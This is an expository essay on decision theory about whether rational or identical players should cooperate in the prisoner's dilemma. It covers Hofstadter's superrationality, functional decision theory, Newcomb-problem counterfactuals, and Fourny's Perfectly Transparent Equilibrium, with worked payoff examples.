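The dominance argument for defecting compares Ben's options in each column of the payoff table, so it uses all four cells. The symmetry argument first deletes the two cells in which the players choose differently, because identical reasoners make the same choice. The date of Ann's choice makes no difference to this argument. If she wrote her answer on Monday, she used the same reasoning that Ben is using on Tuesday, and that reasoning leads to the same choice on either day.

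The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the usual assumptions of game theory guarantee that both players will make the same choice and know that they will. Theorists stipulate that both players are rational, that both know the game, and that each knows this about the other. The post concludes that two such players must choose alike because the game looks the same from either side. If that is right, theorists who predict mutual defection have overlooked a consequence of their own assumptions.

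### Hofstadter's superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter gave the best-known version of the argument in *Scientific American* in 1983. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, quote his claim that ideal thinkers in the same situation will all reach the same answer, "so long as reasoning alone is the ultimate justification for their conclusion". Two good mathematicians working on the same problem will also reach the same answer, but knowing this doesn't change the answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the answers will match can change the answer, because it leaves a player fewer outcomes to compare. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they take this into account before they choose. A superrational player will still defect against someone who reasons by dominance.

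Tohmé and Viglizzo define an outcome as superrational if every player makes the same choice and no other common choice would give any of them more. To apply this test, we consider what happens if all players switch together, whereas for a Nash equilibrium we consider what happens if one player switches alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is superrational, while mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium.

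The definition works best in symmetric games, where a common choice gives every player the same payoff and there is always a best one. In the Battle of the Sexes the players prefer different meeting places, so no common choice is best for both and the game has no superrational outcome. (Ghislain Fourny has extended the idea to asymmetric games by assuming perfect prediction.)

Matching choices can also be bad for everyone. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, an umpire will give $1,000,000 to whoever sends in a letter, but only if exactly one letter arrives. If all the players send one, or none does, nobody gets anything. Superrational players therefore all send a letter with the same probability, and Tohmé and Viglizzo show that with n players the best probability is 1/n. With 20 players, each sends a letter with probability 1/20, and the chance that exactly one arrives is about 38 percent.

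Ann and Ben could also randomise. If each cooperates with probability x, using separate dice, each expects a payoff of 1 + x, so they do best by cooperating for certain. But if the payoffs were 300, 12, 1 and −5, the best common probability of cooperating would be about 0.52, and each player would expect about 77 rather than the 12 from certain cooperation. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator is then so large that both players gain from a chance that their choices will differ. The claim that only two outcomes are possible therefore assumes that the players have no independent source of chance.

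The definition identifies the best common choice for players who will choose alike, but gives them no reason to expect that they will. Tohmé and Viglizzo supply that reason separately, by modelling players whose beliefs restrict which choices they regard as conceivable. The philosopher Haim Gaifman doubts that rationality alone can supply it. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), he points out that a problem may not have a unique rational solution, and that assuming it has one and solving it on that basis does not prove that it does.

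### Exact copies

The twin case removes this doubt by making Ann and Ben exact copies of one deterministic computer program, which always gives the same output for the same inputs, and giving both copies the same inputs. Each copy cares only about its own payoff, and no signal can pass between their rooms. Their choices will match whether or not the problem has a unique rational solution, because the copies will also share any mistake.

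Ben cannot make his choice differ from Ann's by acting on a whim, because she will have the same whim. If he does a long calculation and cooperates only if the result is odd, she does the same calculation and gets the same result. The tickle defence doesn't help a defector either, because a copy shares the defector's inclinations and every step from them to the choice.

The copies must receive the same inputs, though, and this condition is easy to violate. Suppose a light in Ben's room shows that Ann has already chosen, and Ann saw no such light when she chose. Ben might reason that her choice is fixed and that he may as well defect, while Ann had no reason to think this about him. Whether they still choose alike depends on how their program responds to the light. Ben's learning that Ann chose first can therefore make their choices differ, even though the order alone cannot.

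### One procedure behind both choices

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use the twin case to introduce a theory meant to explain why Ben should cooperate. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. Ann and Ben both compute this function, just as two calculators may both compute 6288 + 1048. Both calculators display 7336 because that is the sum, and neither display explains the other. Likewise, the function's output is logically prior to both players' acts, and neither act is prior to the other.

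Ben then asks what would happen if the procedure he is using returned "cooperate", and what would happen if it returned "defect". Ann's act would change with his, so he compares the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation to a function "subjunctive dependence", and they distinguish it from ordinary correlation. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but if the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink. They also distinguish it from sharing a common cause, because humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe might discover arithmetic separately and build calculators that agree, with no event in their histories to explain the agreement. Spohn needed a common cause to entangle the players' decision situations, whereas functional decision theory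 needs only that both players carry out the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a mathematical function is, or whether it exists apart from the systems that compute it.

Let a be the probability that Ann cooperates on the supposition that Ben cooperates, and b the probability that she cooperates on the supposition that he defects. As before, cooperating is better for Ben when a − b is more than 1/2. This holds in all three theories, which differ in what Ben should suppose.

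| Theory | What Ben supposes | a − b for exact copies | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | He learns that he performs the act | 1 | Cooperate |
| Causal | His act changes, and so does whatever it causes | 0 | Defect |
| Functional | The shared procedure has a different output | 1 | Cooperate |

In formal terms, a functional reasoner makes the same kind of substitution as Sjölander's causal reasoner, but in the equation for the procedure's output rather than the one for his own act. He then works out the consequences for every act that depends on that output. (In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the procedure returns a policy rather than a single act.)

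Functional and evidential reasoners both cooperate with an exact copy, but they differ in the smoking lesion problem. The gene makes people smoke without carrying out their reasoning, so a functional reasoner holds the probability that he has the gene fixed when he compares his options. He therefore smokes, and does not need the tickle defence to justify it. Levinstein and Soares (2020) say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that evidential decision theory takes spurious correlations into account when making a decision, while causal decision theory dismisses relevant correlations as spurious.

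The theories also differ when a player is sure of what he will do. If Ben is certain that he will cooperate, an evidential assessment of defecting requires dividing by zero, a problem Spohn had to work around. A functional reasoner can still set the procedure's output to "defect" and see what follows. When he supposes this different output, Ann's act changes too, so he does not conclude that defecting would get him 3, even though he is sure that she will cooperate.

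Part of the case for the theory is a version of the argument about which players end up richer. In the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that we should judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. A causal reasoner will again reply that the cooperators had better partners. *Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, but *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a forum post about the original paper, observes that academic decision theorists have mostly not taken the theory seriously.

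### Whether a certain match implies dependence

A causal reasoner can grant that Ann and Ben are certain to match and still reject the conclusion that Ben should cooperate. Suppose both cooperate. Ben's argument depends on the further claim that Ann would have defected if he had, and the match between their actual choices doesn't establish that. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument the "fallacy of the twins".

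Two identical alarm clocks set for seven will ring together, but if someone takes the battery out of one at five to seven, the other will still ring. The causal reasoner thinks of Ben choosing differently in this way, as a change in his room that cannot affect Ann. The functional reasoner thinks of it as being like a change to the design that both clocks follow. We cannot tell from a record of matched pairs which of them is right, because both expect every pair to match.

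Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the causal comparison misdescribes the situation. When a causal reasoner asks what would have happened if he had chosen differently, he imagines that his copy, which is known to be perfect, fails to copy him this one time. Suppose Ben thinks that Ann, his exact copy, will cooperate with probability 0.1. On the causal calculation, cooperating is worth 0.2 and defecting is worth 1.2. But Ann will choose whatever Ben chooses, so he will get 2 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, and he should expect neither 0.2 nor 1.2.

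The same thing can happen without a second player. The post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a choice between a red voucher and a blue one. A buyer pays $10 for a voucher if yesterday's state of the universe would have caused the seller to choose blue, and $1 otherwise. He adds $5 if the voucher is red. In a deterministic world, someone who picks blue gets $10 and someone who picks red gets $6. A causal reasoner holds yesterday fixed and picks red, because this adds $5 whatever yesterday was like. But to get $15, the reasoner would have to pick red even though yesterday's state of the universe caused them to pick blue.

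These examples make the causal comparison look strange, but they don't refute it. A causal reasoner uses the impossible case to isolate the difference his act makes, without claiming that anyone will collect the $15. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the hypothetical cases on both sides contain impossibilities. They prefer their own because agents who use them end up with more.

### Whether Ben could have chosen otherwise

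The symmetry argument excludes the outcomes in which the players choose differently, because those outcomes are impossible. But if the copies are deterministic, one of the two remaining outcomes is also impossible. Suppose the program will defect given these inputs. Mutual cooperation is then just as inconsistent with the program and its inputs as an outcome in which only Ben defects. If Ben deletes every impossible cell from the table, only mutual defection remains, and he has no other outcome to compare it with.

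The supposition "if I cooperated" is also a problem, because it contradicts a full description of the program and its inputs. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so Ben can prove both that he would get 2 if he cooperated and that he would get 0.

The usual reply relies on what Ben knows. An option is possible for a deliberator, in the sense that matters for choice, as long as she has not ruled it out. Ben knows from the description of the game that he and Ann will match. He does not yet know what the program returns, because deliberating is how he finds out. So he can rule out the mixed outcomes, but both matched outcomes remain open to him. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* takes this view and suggests that making a decision is finding out what one will do.

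Gaifman reports a related thesis from the philosopher Isaac Levi that an agent cannot know what she will choose while she is still deliberating, because knowing it would end the deliberation. She also cannot rule out an option and still treat it as one she could take. On this view, Ben's deliberation isn't pointless even though an outside observer could calculate his choice in advance.

This reply lets Ben compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, but it weakens the claim that his reasoning differs from evidential reasoning. If both outcomes are possible only in the sense that Ben has not ruled them out, he is asking what he would learn about Ann if he found that he had cooperated. An evidential reasoner with a match probability of 1 asks the same question. To claim that Ann's choice would actually be different if his were, Ben needs a counterfactual that still makes sense once he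 knows what the program returns.

### Choices as premises

Gaifman accepts that options must remain open during deliberation, but he uses this idea against the symmetry argument. He proposes an acyclicity principle: an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the option, but not, in any essential way, to her choosing it. He allows an exception for signals to other people. For example, someone can meet a friend at the airport so that the friend will know she chose to come.

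Gaifman motivates the principle with a puzzle. Adam can take one box containing $10, or that box and another that also contains $10. A trustworthy man then promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Adam might take only one box to earn the bonus. But giving up $10 to gain $100 would be rational, so he would not earn it. Taking both boxes then seems irrational, so perhaps that would earn him the bonus, but then it would be rational too. Gaifman's solution is that Adam cannot count the promise among his reasons, because whether he earns the bonus depends on how he chooses, so he should ignore it and take the $20.

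In a second puzzle, Eve asks an adviser with an excellent record whether to lend money to a friend. The adviser warns her not to, but predicts that she will. If Eve takes the advice, she makes the prediction false and damages the record that was her reason for taking the advice. If she ignores the advice, she improves the record and so has more reason to take it. Gaifman again removes the premise that causes the problem, so that Eve can use the warning but not the prediction of her own choice.

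Gaifman finds the same circle in Hofstadter's argument. Ben reasons that he and Ann are both rational, so if he chooses to cooperate, she will choose to as well, and he concludes that he should. The premise refers to his choosing, and he cannot restate it in terms of the acts alone, because only the players' rationality connects their acts. Taking the reasoning a step further undermines his conclusion. Since Ann is rational, she will accept the argument and cooperate, and then he does better by defecting. Gaifman thinks the argument from similar twins fails for the same reason.

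The second round holds Ann's cooperation fixed while Ben's choice varies. A functional reasoner can stop at the first conclusion by denying that Ben may reason this way. Gaifman would answer that Ben still needs a reason to deny it, and that the reason cannot come from an assumption about what he himself will choose.

Gaifman does allow one version of the argument. If Ben knows facts, other than the players' reasons, that make Ann likely to do whatever he does, he can calculate without circularity that cooperating has the higher expected payoff. Exact copies seem to fit this version. That they run the same code on the same inputs is a fact about machines, which Ben could check before deliberating, and it guarantees that they act alike even if neither is rational.

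The principle still doesn't settle the main question, which is whether Ben's choice has any bearing on Ann's. Gaifman tells agents to treat an event as probabilistically independent of their choice if they judge that the choice has no bearing on it. They can usually rely on causation to make this judgment, but he admits that causation may not be enough in cases as extreme as Newcomb's problem. If Ben judges that his choice has no bearing on Ann's, he should assign her cooperation the same probability whether he cooperates or defects, and so he defects. If he judges that it does have a bearing, he may cooperate.

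### Counterfactuals with impossible antecedents

Yudkowsky and Soares want Ben to be able to say what would happen if the procedure returned something other than what it does. A function has its output by necessity, so supposing that the procedure returns the other of his two options contradicts a mathematical truth. Philosophers call a counterfactual that starts from an impossible supposition a counterpossible.

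Ordinary counterfactuals don't raise this problem. To judge whether Monday's remark would have been false if the library had stayed open on Friday, one can imagine a situation much like the actual one in which the pipe doesn't burst. But if the procedure returns "defect", there is no possible situation in which it returns "cooperate" on the same inputs. The standard analysis considers the possible situations most like the actual one, so it counts any counterfactual with an impossible antecedent as trivially true. "If the procedure returned 'cooperate', Ann would cooperate" and "if the procedure returned 'cooperate', Ann would defect" are then both true, so Ben cannot use such statements to choose.

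Functional decision theory therefore needs another way to decide which facts change with the output and which stay the same. Suppose 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Every working calculator would presumably display 7337 for that sum, but it is less clear whether 6288 + 1049 would then be 7338, or whether 7337 − 1048 would still be 6289. Keeping the rest of arithmetic as it is contradicts the supposition, but if too much of it changes, nobody can say what the calculators would display.

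Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of logical dependence. Their formula requires a graph that shows how a change in the procedure's output would affect everything else, and they assume that the agent already has one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to infer causal graphs from observations and experiments, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no such method for logical dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of the theory.

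Ben could try to avoid the impossible supposition that his procedure returns something else by supposing that he uses a different procedure, such as one that always cooperates. This is consistent, but he must then say which procedure Ann uses. If she keeps the original one, he has changed only his own act, as a causal reasoner would. If hers must behave like his new one, he needs to know how everything that depends on the original procedure would change. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this proposal for Newcomb's problem and reject it because it leads back to the original difficulty.

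They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People can also tell when someone is predicting them, and can think about how their choices bear on the prediction. These examples show that people can reason sensibly before they know a mathematical answer, but they leave open the harder case for the theory, which is whether there is a fact about what would follow from an answer people know to be wrong.

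Yudkowsky and Soares also reply to the objection that nobody can control a mathematical function. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature leave an agent only one physical act she can perform. If having only one possible output rules out control over the function, they argue, having only one possible act rules out control over the act, which is equally a problem for causal decision theory. This answers a general complaint about determinism, but it does not show that functional and causal decision theory face the same difficulty. A different output would contradict mathematics, while a different act would contradict only the actual past or laws. Causal decision theorists also have a worked-out method for supposing that an agent acts differently.

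For exact copies, the missing method may matter little in practice. Anyone who accepts that Ben can suppose his program has a different output will agree that both copies' acts would change. The method matters more when Ann's program is only similar to Ben's, because Ben then has to know whether her program's output would change too.

### Players who are only partly alike

Two people are never exact copies, so the symmetry argument must rely on a weaker form of likeness to apply to them. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that many differences are irrelevant. Ben would have no new reason to defect if his copy had different hair or liked different food. The players need to be alike only in how they decide what to do in prisoner's dilemmas.

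Similar construction does not guarantee similar results, however. Gaifman imagines tossing two identical coins in separate rooms. Over many tosses, both will come up heads about equally often, but the result of one toss is no evidence about the other. He uses this example against Lewis's suggestion that a fairly similar prisoner can serve as a replica. Gaifman points out that even the threshold of 0.5005 for Newcomb's sums amounts to a correlation of 0.001 between the choices, and that one would need very strong evidence to accept any correlation at all between separate coins. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, the 3/4 threshold corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Unlike the deterministic copies, the coins receive different inputs, because no two tosses are quite the same.

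For a functional reasoner, the likeness also has to be the right kind. Suppose that with probability s Ann carries out the same procedure as Ben on the same inputs, and that otherwise she decides in an unrelated way and cooperates with probability q.

- If the procedure returns "cooperate", she cooperates with probability s + (1 − s)q.
- If the procedure returns "defect", she cooperates with probability (1 − s)q.

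The difference between these probabilities is s, so Ben should cooperate if s is more than 1/2, whatever q is. If q and s are both 1/2, the match probability is 3/4.

The match probability can be much higher than s. Suppose that Ann and Ben match with probability 0.9, but s is only 0.3 and the rest of the agreement comes from their shared upbringing. An evidential reasoner who cannot separate the two sources uses 0.9 and cooperates. A functional reasoner holds the upbringing fixed. If q is 0.5, he values cooperating at 1.3 and defecting at 1.7, so he defects.

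This calculation treats s as a known number, but it is hard to say what would make two people's procedures the same. Calculators with different circuits can compute the same sum, so the procedures need not match in every detail. Giving the same answer is not enough, either. Suppose Ann is replaced by a machine that prints "cooperate" whatever its inputs, and Ben cooperates after an hour's thought. Their outputs match, but the machine would have printed the same word even if Ben's reasoning had led him to defect. Real people fall somewhere between this machine and an exact copy. Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors and randomness weaken the dependence without removing it, but they offer no general way to measure the dependence between two partly similar reasoners.

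Ben must also be able to recognise that Ann reasons as he does. A commenter on *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that it must be common knowledge that the players decide for the same reasons, and that one player's word is not enough. If Ben cooperates with anyone who claims to follow functional decision theory, Ann can make that claim and defect, getting 3 while he gets 0.

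## When a prediction depends on the choice it predicts

Ben may have grounds for thinking Ann's choice depends on his, even if they reason quite differently, because she might be able to predict him. Suppose she writes down on Monday what he will do on Tuesday, and her predictions are always right. Her prediction comes before his choice in time, but on one view it is logically later. What he does on Tuesday explains why she was right on Monday, and she would have predicted something else if he had been going to act differently.

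An accurate prediction does not by itself determine what Ann should do. The predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the box according to a known rule, but Ann has her own payoffs, and if she foresees that Ben will cooperate, she can get 3 by defecting. An argument from prediction to cooperation must show both that the prediction depends on the choice and that players who predict each other would respond by cooperating.

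### Foreknowledge and truth

Craig defends the first claim for a predictor who foreknows the choice. He uses Newcomb's problem to ask whether people can act freely if God knows in advance what they will do, and he takes from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga an argument for taking one box:

1. If the player were to take both boxes, God would have believed that he would take both.
2. If the player were to take both boxes and God had believed that he would, the opaque box would be empty.
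3. So if the player were to take both boxes, the opaque box would be empty.

A parallel argument shows that the $1,000,000 would be there if he took one box. (The second premise repeats the supposition of the first because counterfactuals do not chain in general. From "if A were true, B would be" and "if B were true, C would be", it does not follow that C would be true if A were.)

The philosopher J. L. Mackie and others objected that this requires backward causation, because the choice would have to cause the earlier prediction, which in turn determines the money. Craig replies that they confuse causing something with making a statement true. If the player takes one box on Tuesday, he makes true both the statement "he takes one box on Tuesday" and the statement "he will take one box on Tuesday", said on Monday. His choice doesn't cause anything on Monday, because the relation between a true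 statement and the fact it describes is not causal. God knows every true statement, so on Monday he believes this one, and Craig holds that this link is not causal either.

The first of these links is easier to accept. A burst pipe that shut the library on Friday made Monday's remark true, but the speaker would have said the same words if the pipe had held. The $1,000,000, by contrast, would have been in another place on Monday if the player had chosen otherwise. Craig can connect the truth of a statement to the position of the money only because his predictor knows all truths. A predictor without that power has to rely on evidence available on Monday, such as the player's character, and the player's choice does not supply that evidence.

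Craig accepts that this limits the argument. He says that in Nozick's original version, the player's choice has no more influence on the money than the scholarly man's choice of career had on who his father was. Nozick said that the player should take one box if the predictor somehow sees the future. So Craig's argument implies that Ann's prediction depends on Ben's choice if she foresees it, but not if she only infers it from what she knows about him.

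Some philosophers think an infallible predictor would leave the player with no choice. Don Locke argued that once the predictor has made its prediction, the player can no more choose otherwise than it can go back and predict otherwise. Craig answers that if God foreknows that the player will take one box, it follows that he will not take both, but not that he could not. Had he taken both, God would have believed all along that he would. The player cannot make God's belief false, but Craig doesn't count this as a loss of freedom, because making it false would require the player to both do something and not do it.

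Dennis Ahern pointed out an uncomfortable consequence of this view. A player who takes one box can be sure that the two boxes together hold $1,001,000, yet he has to say that he would not have got that sum by taking both. Craig calls this strange but not contradictory. He also considers a player who can see the $1,000,000 before choosing. Craig says this player would realise that he is going to take one box, and would know that if he were to take both, the money he had seen would turn out to be a hallucination or in some way unreal. This is hard to accept, and a causal reasoner will see it as a reason to deny that the prediction depends on the choice.

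### Whether the past may vary with the choice

Craig also distinguishes a predictor that is never in fact wrong from one that cannot be wrong. The difference matters because, on the standard analysis, which Lewis formalised, the truth of a counterfactual depends on the possible worlds most like the actual one. If the predictor cannot be wrong, it errs in no possible world, so even the closest world in which the player chooses differently contains a different prediction. Plantinga's first premise is then true on anyone's reading.

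If the predictor is merely never wrong, the answer depends on which similarities between possible worlds count most. On Lewis's standard reading, the closest worlds keep the past as it was, so in the closest world where Ben cooperates, what Ann wrote on the paper in the drawer is unchanged. A "backtracking" counterfactual, such as "if he had cooperated, she would have predicted it," instead lets the past vary with the present. Lewis allows that some conversations call for backtracking, but he denies that Newcomb's problem does. In his view, a two-boxer is right to say that he would have been $1,000 poorer had he taken one box.

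Terence Horgan, whose argument Craig reports and extends, thinks that Newcomb's problem calls for backtracking. He proposes that the closest worlds should keep the predictor accurate, even if that requires a slightly different past. He argues for this from the player's beliefs rather than from counterfactuals. The player is almost certain that the predictor has got this choice right, and this certainty doesn't depend on any view about which choice it will be. Worlds in which the predictor errs are therefore irrelevant to the decision, and the player should use a reading of the counterfactuals that leaves them out. Horgan says that a two-boxer has no comparable argument for the standard reading and can only repeat that the money is either there or not.

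Isaac Levi pointed out that Horgan's argument requires the predictor to be right about most of the players who make each choice. It isn't enough for most forecasts of each kind to come true. Suppose the predictor forecasts two boxes for 990 out of 1,000 players and is right about 891 of them, and forecasts one box for the other 10 and is right about 9. Nine in ten forecasts of each kind come true, but 108 players took one box and only 9 of them, about 8 percent, found the $1,000,000. Horgan replied by stipulating that nearly all one-boxers have received the $1,000,000 and nearly all two-boxers only $1,000. Craig thinks Nozick's original problem already included this condition.

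Ellery Eells accused Horgan of arguing in a circle. If being certain of the predictor's success "independently" of the choice means that the predictor would succeed whichever choice the player made, Horgan has already assumed a backtracking counterfactual. Horgan answered that he meant only that the player can derive the certainty from the predictor's record, without using a counterfactual or any premise about how likely the player is to take one box or two. Eells also proposed a reading on which the closest world may differ from the actual one only in what the act causes. Horgan replied that this restates the two-boxer's position without giving a further reason for it.

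Horgan later conceded that the dispute is a "hopeless stalemate", because a two-boxer can refuse to give a defence that avoids counterfactuals. Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much. He argues that when people disagree about how to read counterfactuals, a fair defence of one reading should not rely on them. He cites Horgan's version of the problem in which taking both boxes leads to the player's death, so a two-boxer who refuses to justify his reading and acts on it will die.

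The stakes are higher in this case, but the argument is unchanged. Lewis's two-boxer would say that the prediction had already determined his fate and that taking one box would not have saved him. Horgan's own argument also still has a gap, because being certain that the predictor is right about the choice one makes is different from knowing that it would have been right about the other choice. Craig's other defence is a table by John Ferejohn whose columns are "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is incorrect". It corresponds to Ben's table of matching and opposite choices, and a causal reasoner rejects it for the same reason.

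### Causal and counterfactual independence

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued in 1992 that both sides failed to distinguish causal from counterfactual independence. Causal decision theorists reason that because Ben's choice does not cause Ann's prediction, the prediction would have been the same whatever he chose. Dupuy denies that counterfactual independence follows from causal independence.

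The computer scientist Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, develops this into a theory of choice. He observes that causal decision theory combines Gibbard and Harper's formula for expected utility with the assumption that nothing outside an act's future would have been different had the act been different. Fourny keeps the formula but assumes instead that the prediction would have been correct either way. If Ann's choice would have matched Ben's either way, the formula gives Ben an expected utility of 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 for cooperating and 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 for defecting.

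An evidential reasoner with a match probability of 1 would get the same figures, but Fourny insists that the reasoning is different. Even if Ben already knows that both players will cooperate, he can still ask what would have happened if he had defected. A functional reasoner can also ask this, but an evidential reasoner cannot.

The earlier *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) describes counterfactual dependence, in technical terms, as statistical dependence, which runs equally in both directions. On that account, Ben is again treating his choice as evidence. Fourny's later definition avoids this, but under it no correlation, however strong, can establish the dependence he needs.

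Both papers use entangled particles to show that one kind of independence can hold without the other. On their account, if the measurement on one particle had turned out differently, the measurement on the other would have too, though neither causes the other. The comparison helps Ben less than it seems to, because physicists cannot choose which result a measurement will give. Even if the results depend on each other in this way, nobody can use the dependence to get a better result, whereas Ben would be using his dependence on Ann to decide what to do.

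Dupuy connects the two assumptions to two ways of thinking about time. In what he calls occurring time, the past is fixed and the future branches into the options still open. In projected time, there is a single line of events. The players know it from the start, and if it had been different, they would have known that too. A player in projected time asks which course of events could still happen if everyone had foreseen it.

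### Prediction "in another room"

Fourny applies the idea to games given by a payoff table, where nobody moves first. He says the prediction takes place "in another room" rather than in the past. Ann and Ben each work out from the payoffs and the laws of logic what both will do, so each can predict the other's act without having to do so before it happens.

His solution, the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, rests on two assumptions.

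- **Necessary knowledge of strategies.** The players know what the outcome will be, and if it had been different they would have known that too.
- **Necessary rationality.** The players are rational, and they would still have been rational if any of them had chosen differently.

The second assumption is stronger than the usual one, which is that the players are rational, know this about each other, know that they know it, and so on. The usual assumption concerns only what actually happens, and leaves open whether Ben would still have been rational if he had chosen something else.

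Fourny then removes every outcome that the players could not have foreseen and still rationally chosen. In the prisoner's dilemma this takes two rounds.

Suppose first that Ben cooperates, Ann defects, and Ben knows this. He gets 0. If he had defected, he would have got at least 1 whatever Ann chose in that case, so cooperating was irrational. We can therefore rule out this outcome and, by the same reasoning about Ann, the one in which only Ben defects. This round of elimination requires no assumption about how either choice varies with the other.

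Now suppose that both defect and both know it. Ben gets 1, and whether he is rational depends on what he would have got by cooperating. By assumption, he would still have been rational and known the outcome. But the first round showed that he cannot rationally cooperate while knowing that Ann defects. So Ann would have cooperated, and he would have got 2. Defecting was therefore irrational, so mutual defection is ruled out too.

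| Round | What each player can guarantee | Outcomes removed | Outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, by defecting | 0, 3 and 3, 0 | 2, 2 and 1, 1 |
| 2 | 2, by cooperating | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Fourny gives a separate argument that cooperating is rational. Suppose that both players cooperate. If Ben had defected, Ann would have known it and, being rational, would have defected too, so Ben would have got 1 instead of 2. The argument does not require the players to be alike or the game to be symmetric.

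A causal reasoner will object most strongly to the second round. In the imagined case, Ann's cooperation follows only because Ben would otherwise have acted irrationally, which the theory does not allow. Nothing about Ann herself implies that she would cooperate. The causal reasoner can reply that Ann was going to defect, so if Ben had cooperated, he would have acted irrationally and got 0.

Fourny's argument that cooperating is rational has a different difficulty. It compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, which the second round has already shown to be incompatible with the players' rationality. If the players are rational in every possible world, they never both defect in any of them, so there is nothing to compare mutual cooperation with. Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, deals with this by letting the players' grasp of logic improve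 in stages. At first they also consider worlds where the ordinary laws of logic fail and any change of strategy is possible. They rule out more of these worlds as their reasoning advances. He conjectures that perfect logical insight, rationality and knowledge of strategies cannot all hold in every possible world. So his theory, like functional decision theory, requires reasoning about choices that its own assumptions make impossible.

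### An asymmetric game

The procedure does not rely on symmetry, so it also applies to games where superrationality gives no recommendation. In this example from Fourny, Ben chooses a row, Ann chooses a column, and Ben's payoff is again listed first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The bottom row dominates for Ben because it gives him his highest payoff in every column (7, 8 and 5). If he chooses it, Ann does best with the right column. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where Ben gets 5 and Ann gets 6.

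In the first round of Fourny's procedure, Ben's worst payoffs are 1 in the top row, 0 in the middle and 5 at the bottom, so he can guarantee himself 5. Ann's worst payoffs are 0 on the left, 2 in the centre and 3 on the right, so she can guarantee herself 3. Only three cells give Ben at least 5 and Ann at least 3: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6).

In the second round the players consider only these three. The top row now gives Ben 6 for certain, while the bottom row might give him only 5, so his guarantee rises to 6. Ann gets 8 on the left, 5 in the centre and 6 on the right, so her guarantee rises to 8. Only (6, 8) meets both conditions, and it gives both players more than the Nash equilibrium does.

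If Ann's choice is held fixed, Ben could raise his payoff from 6 to 7 by switching to the bottom row. Fourny's players reject that comparison because the switch would leave Ann with 0, and if she had foreseen it, she would have chosen another column.

### What the procedure guarantees

Fourny assumes that no player is indifferent between any two outcomes and that nobody randomises. Under these conditions he proves three things.

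There is never more than one equilibrium. While two or more outcomes remain, at least one player can guarantee a better payoff than the worst of them gives, so the next round removes at least one outcome. The procedure stops only when one outcome or none is left.

The equilibrium is also Pareto optimal, which means no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. An outcome that was better for both players would also have passed every test the equilibrium passed, so there would be two equilibria.

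In a symmetric game, finally, the equilibrium is the superrational outcome. If the players made different choices in equilibrium, exchanging their roles would give a second equilibrium, so they must choose alike. Since the result is Pareto optimal, it has to be the best of the common choices. (The procedure uses only the ranking of the payoffs, so it recommends cooperation with payoffs of 300, 12, 1 and −5 too, where superrational players who can randomise would do better by defecting nearly half the time.)

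But a game may have no equilibrium of this kind. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight they get 0 each, and if both swerve they get 2 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Swerving guarantees at least 1, so the first round removes the crash, which gives each driver 0. Going straight then guarantees 3, and since no outcome gives both drivers 3, the second round removes every remaining outcome. Superrational drivers both swerve, but that outcome isn't stable for Fourny's drivers, because each would go straight knowing that a crash is impossible. The Battle of the Sexes has no such equilibrium either. In a trial of 12 million games with three options for each player, about 9 million had an equilibrium.

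The result in the prisoner's dilemma depends on assuming correct prediction as well as on not holding the other player's choice fixed. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) compares superrationality with a weaker theory by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass. In their theory, players believe that if one of them chose differently, the others would still be rational, but they need not predict each other correctly. A player rules out an option only if another option's worst payoff is higher than its best. Cooperating can bring Ben anything from 0 to 2, and defecting anything from 1 to 3. These ranges overlap, so when Ann's choice isn't held fixed, he can rationally do either.

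### Games played in sequence

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy had earlier developed a related theory for games in which players take turns and see each other's moves. It is closer to Dupuy's original idea because in these games the prediction does come before the choice in time.

Their simplest example is a game of trust between Peter and Mary. Peter can stop at once, which gives both of them 0, or he can trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives them 1 each, or take 2 for herself and leave him with −1. By backward induction, Mary would take the 2, so Peter stops.

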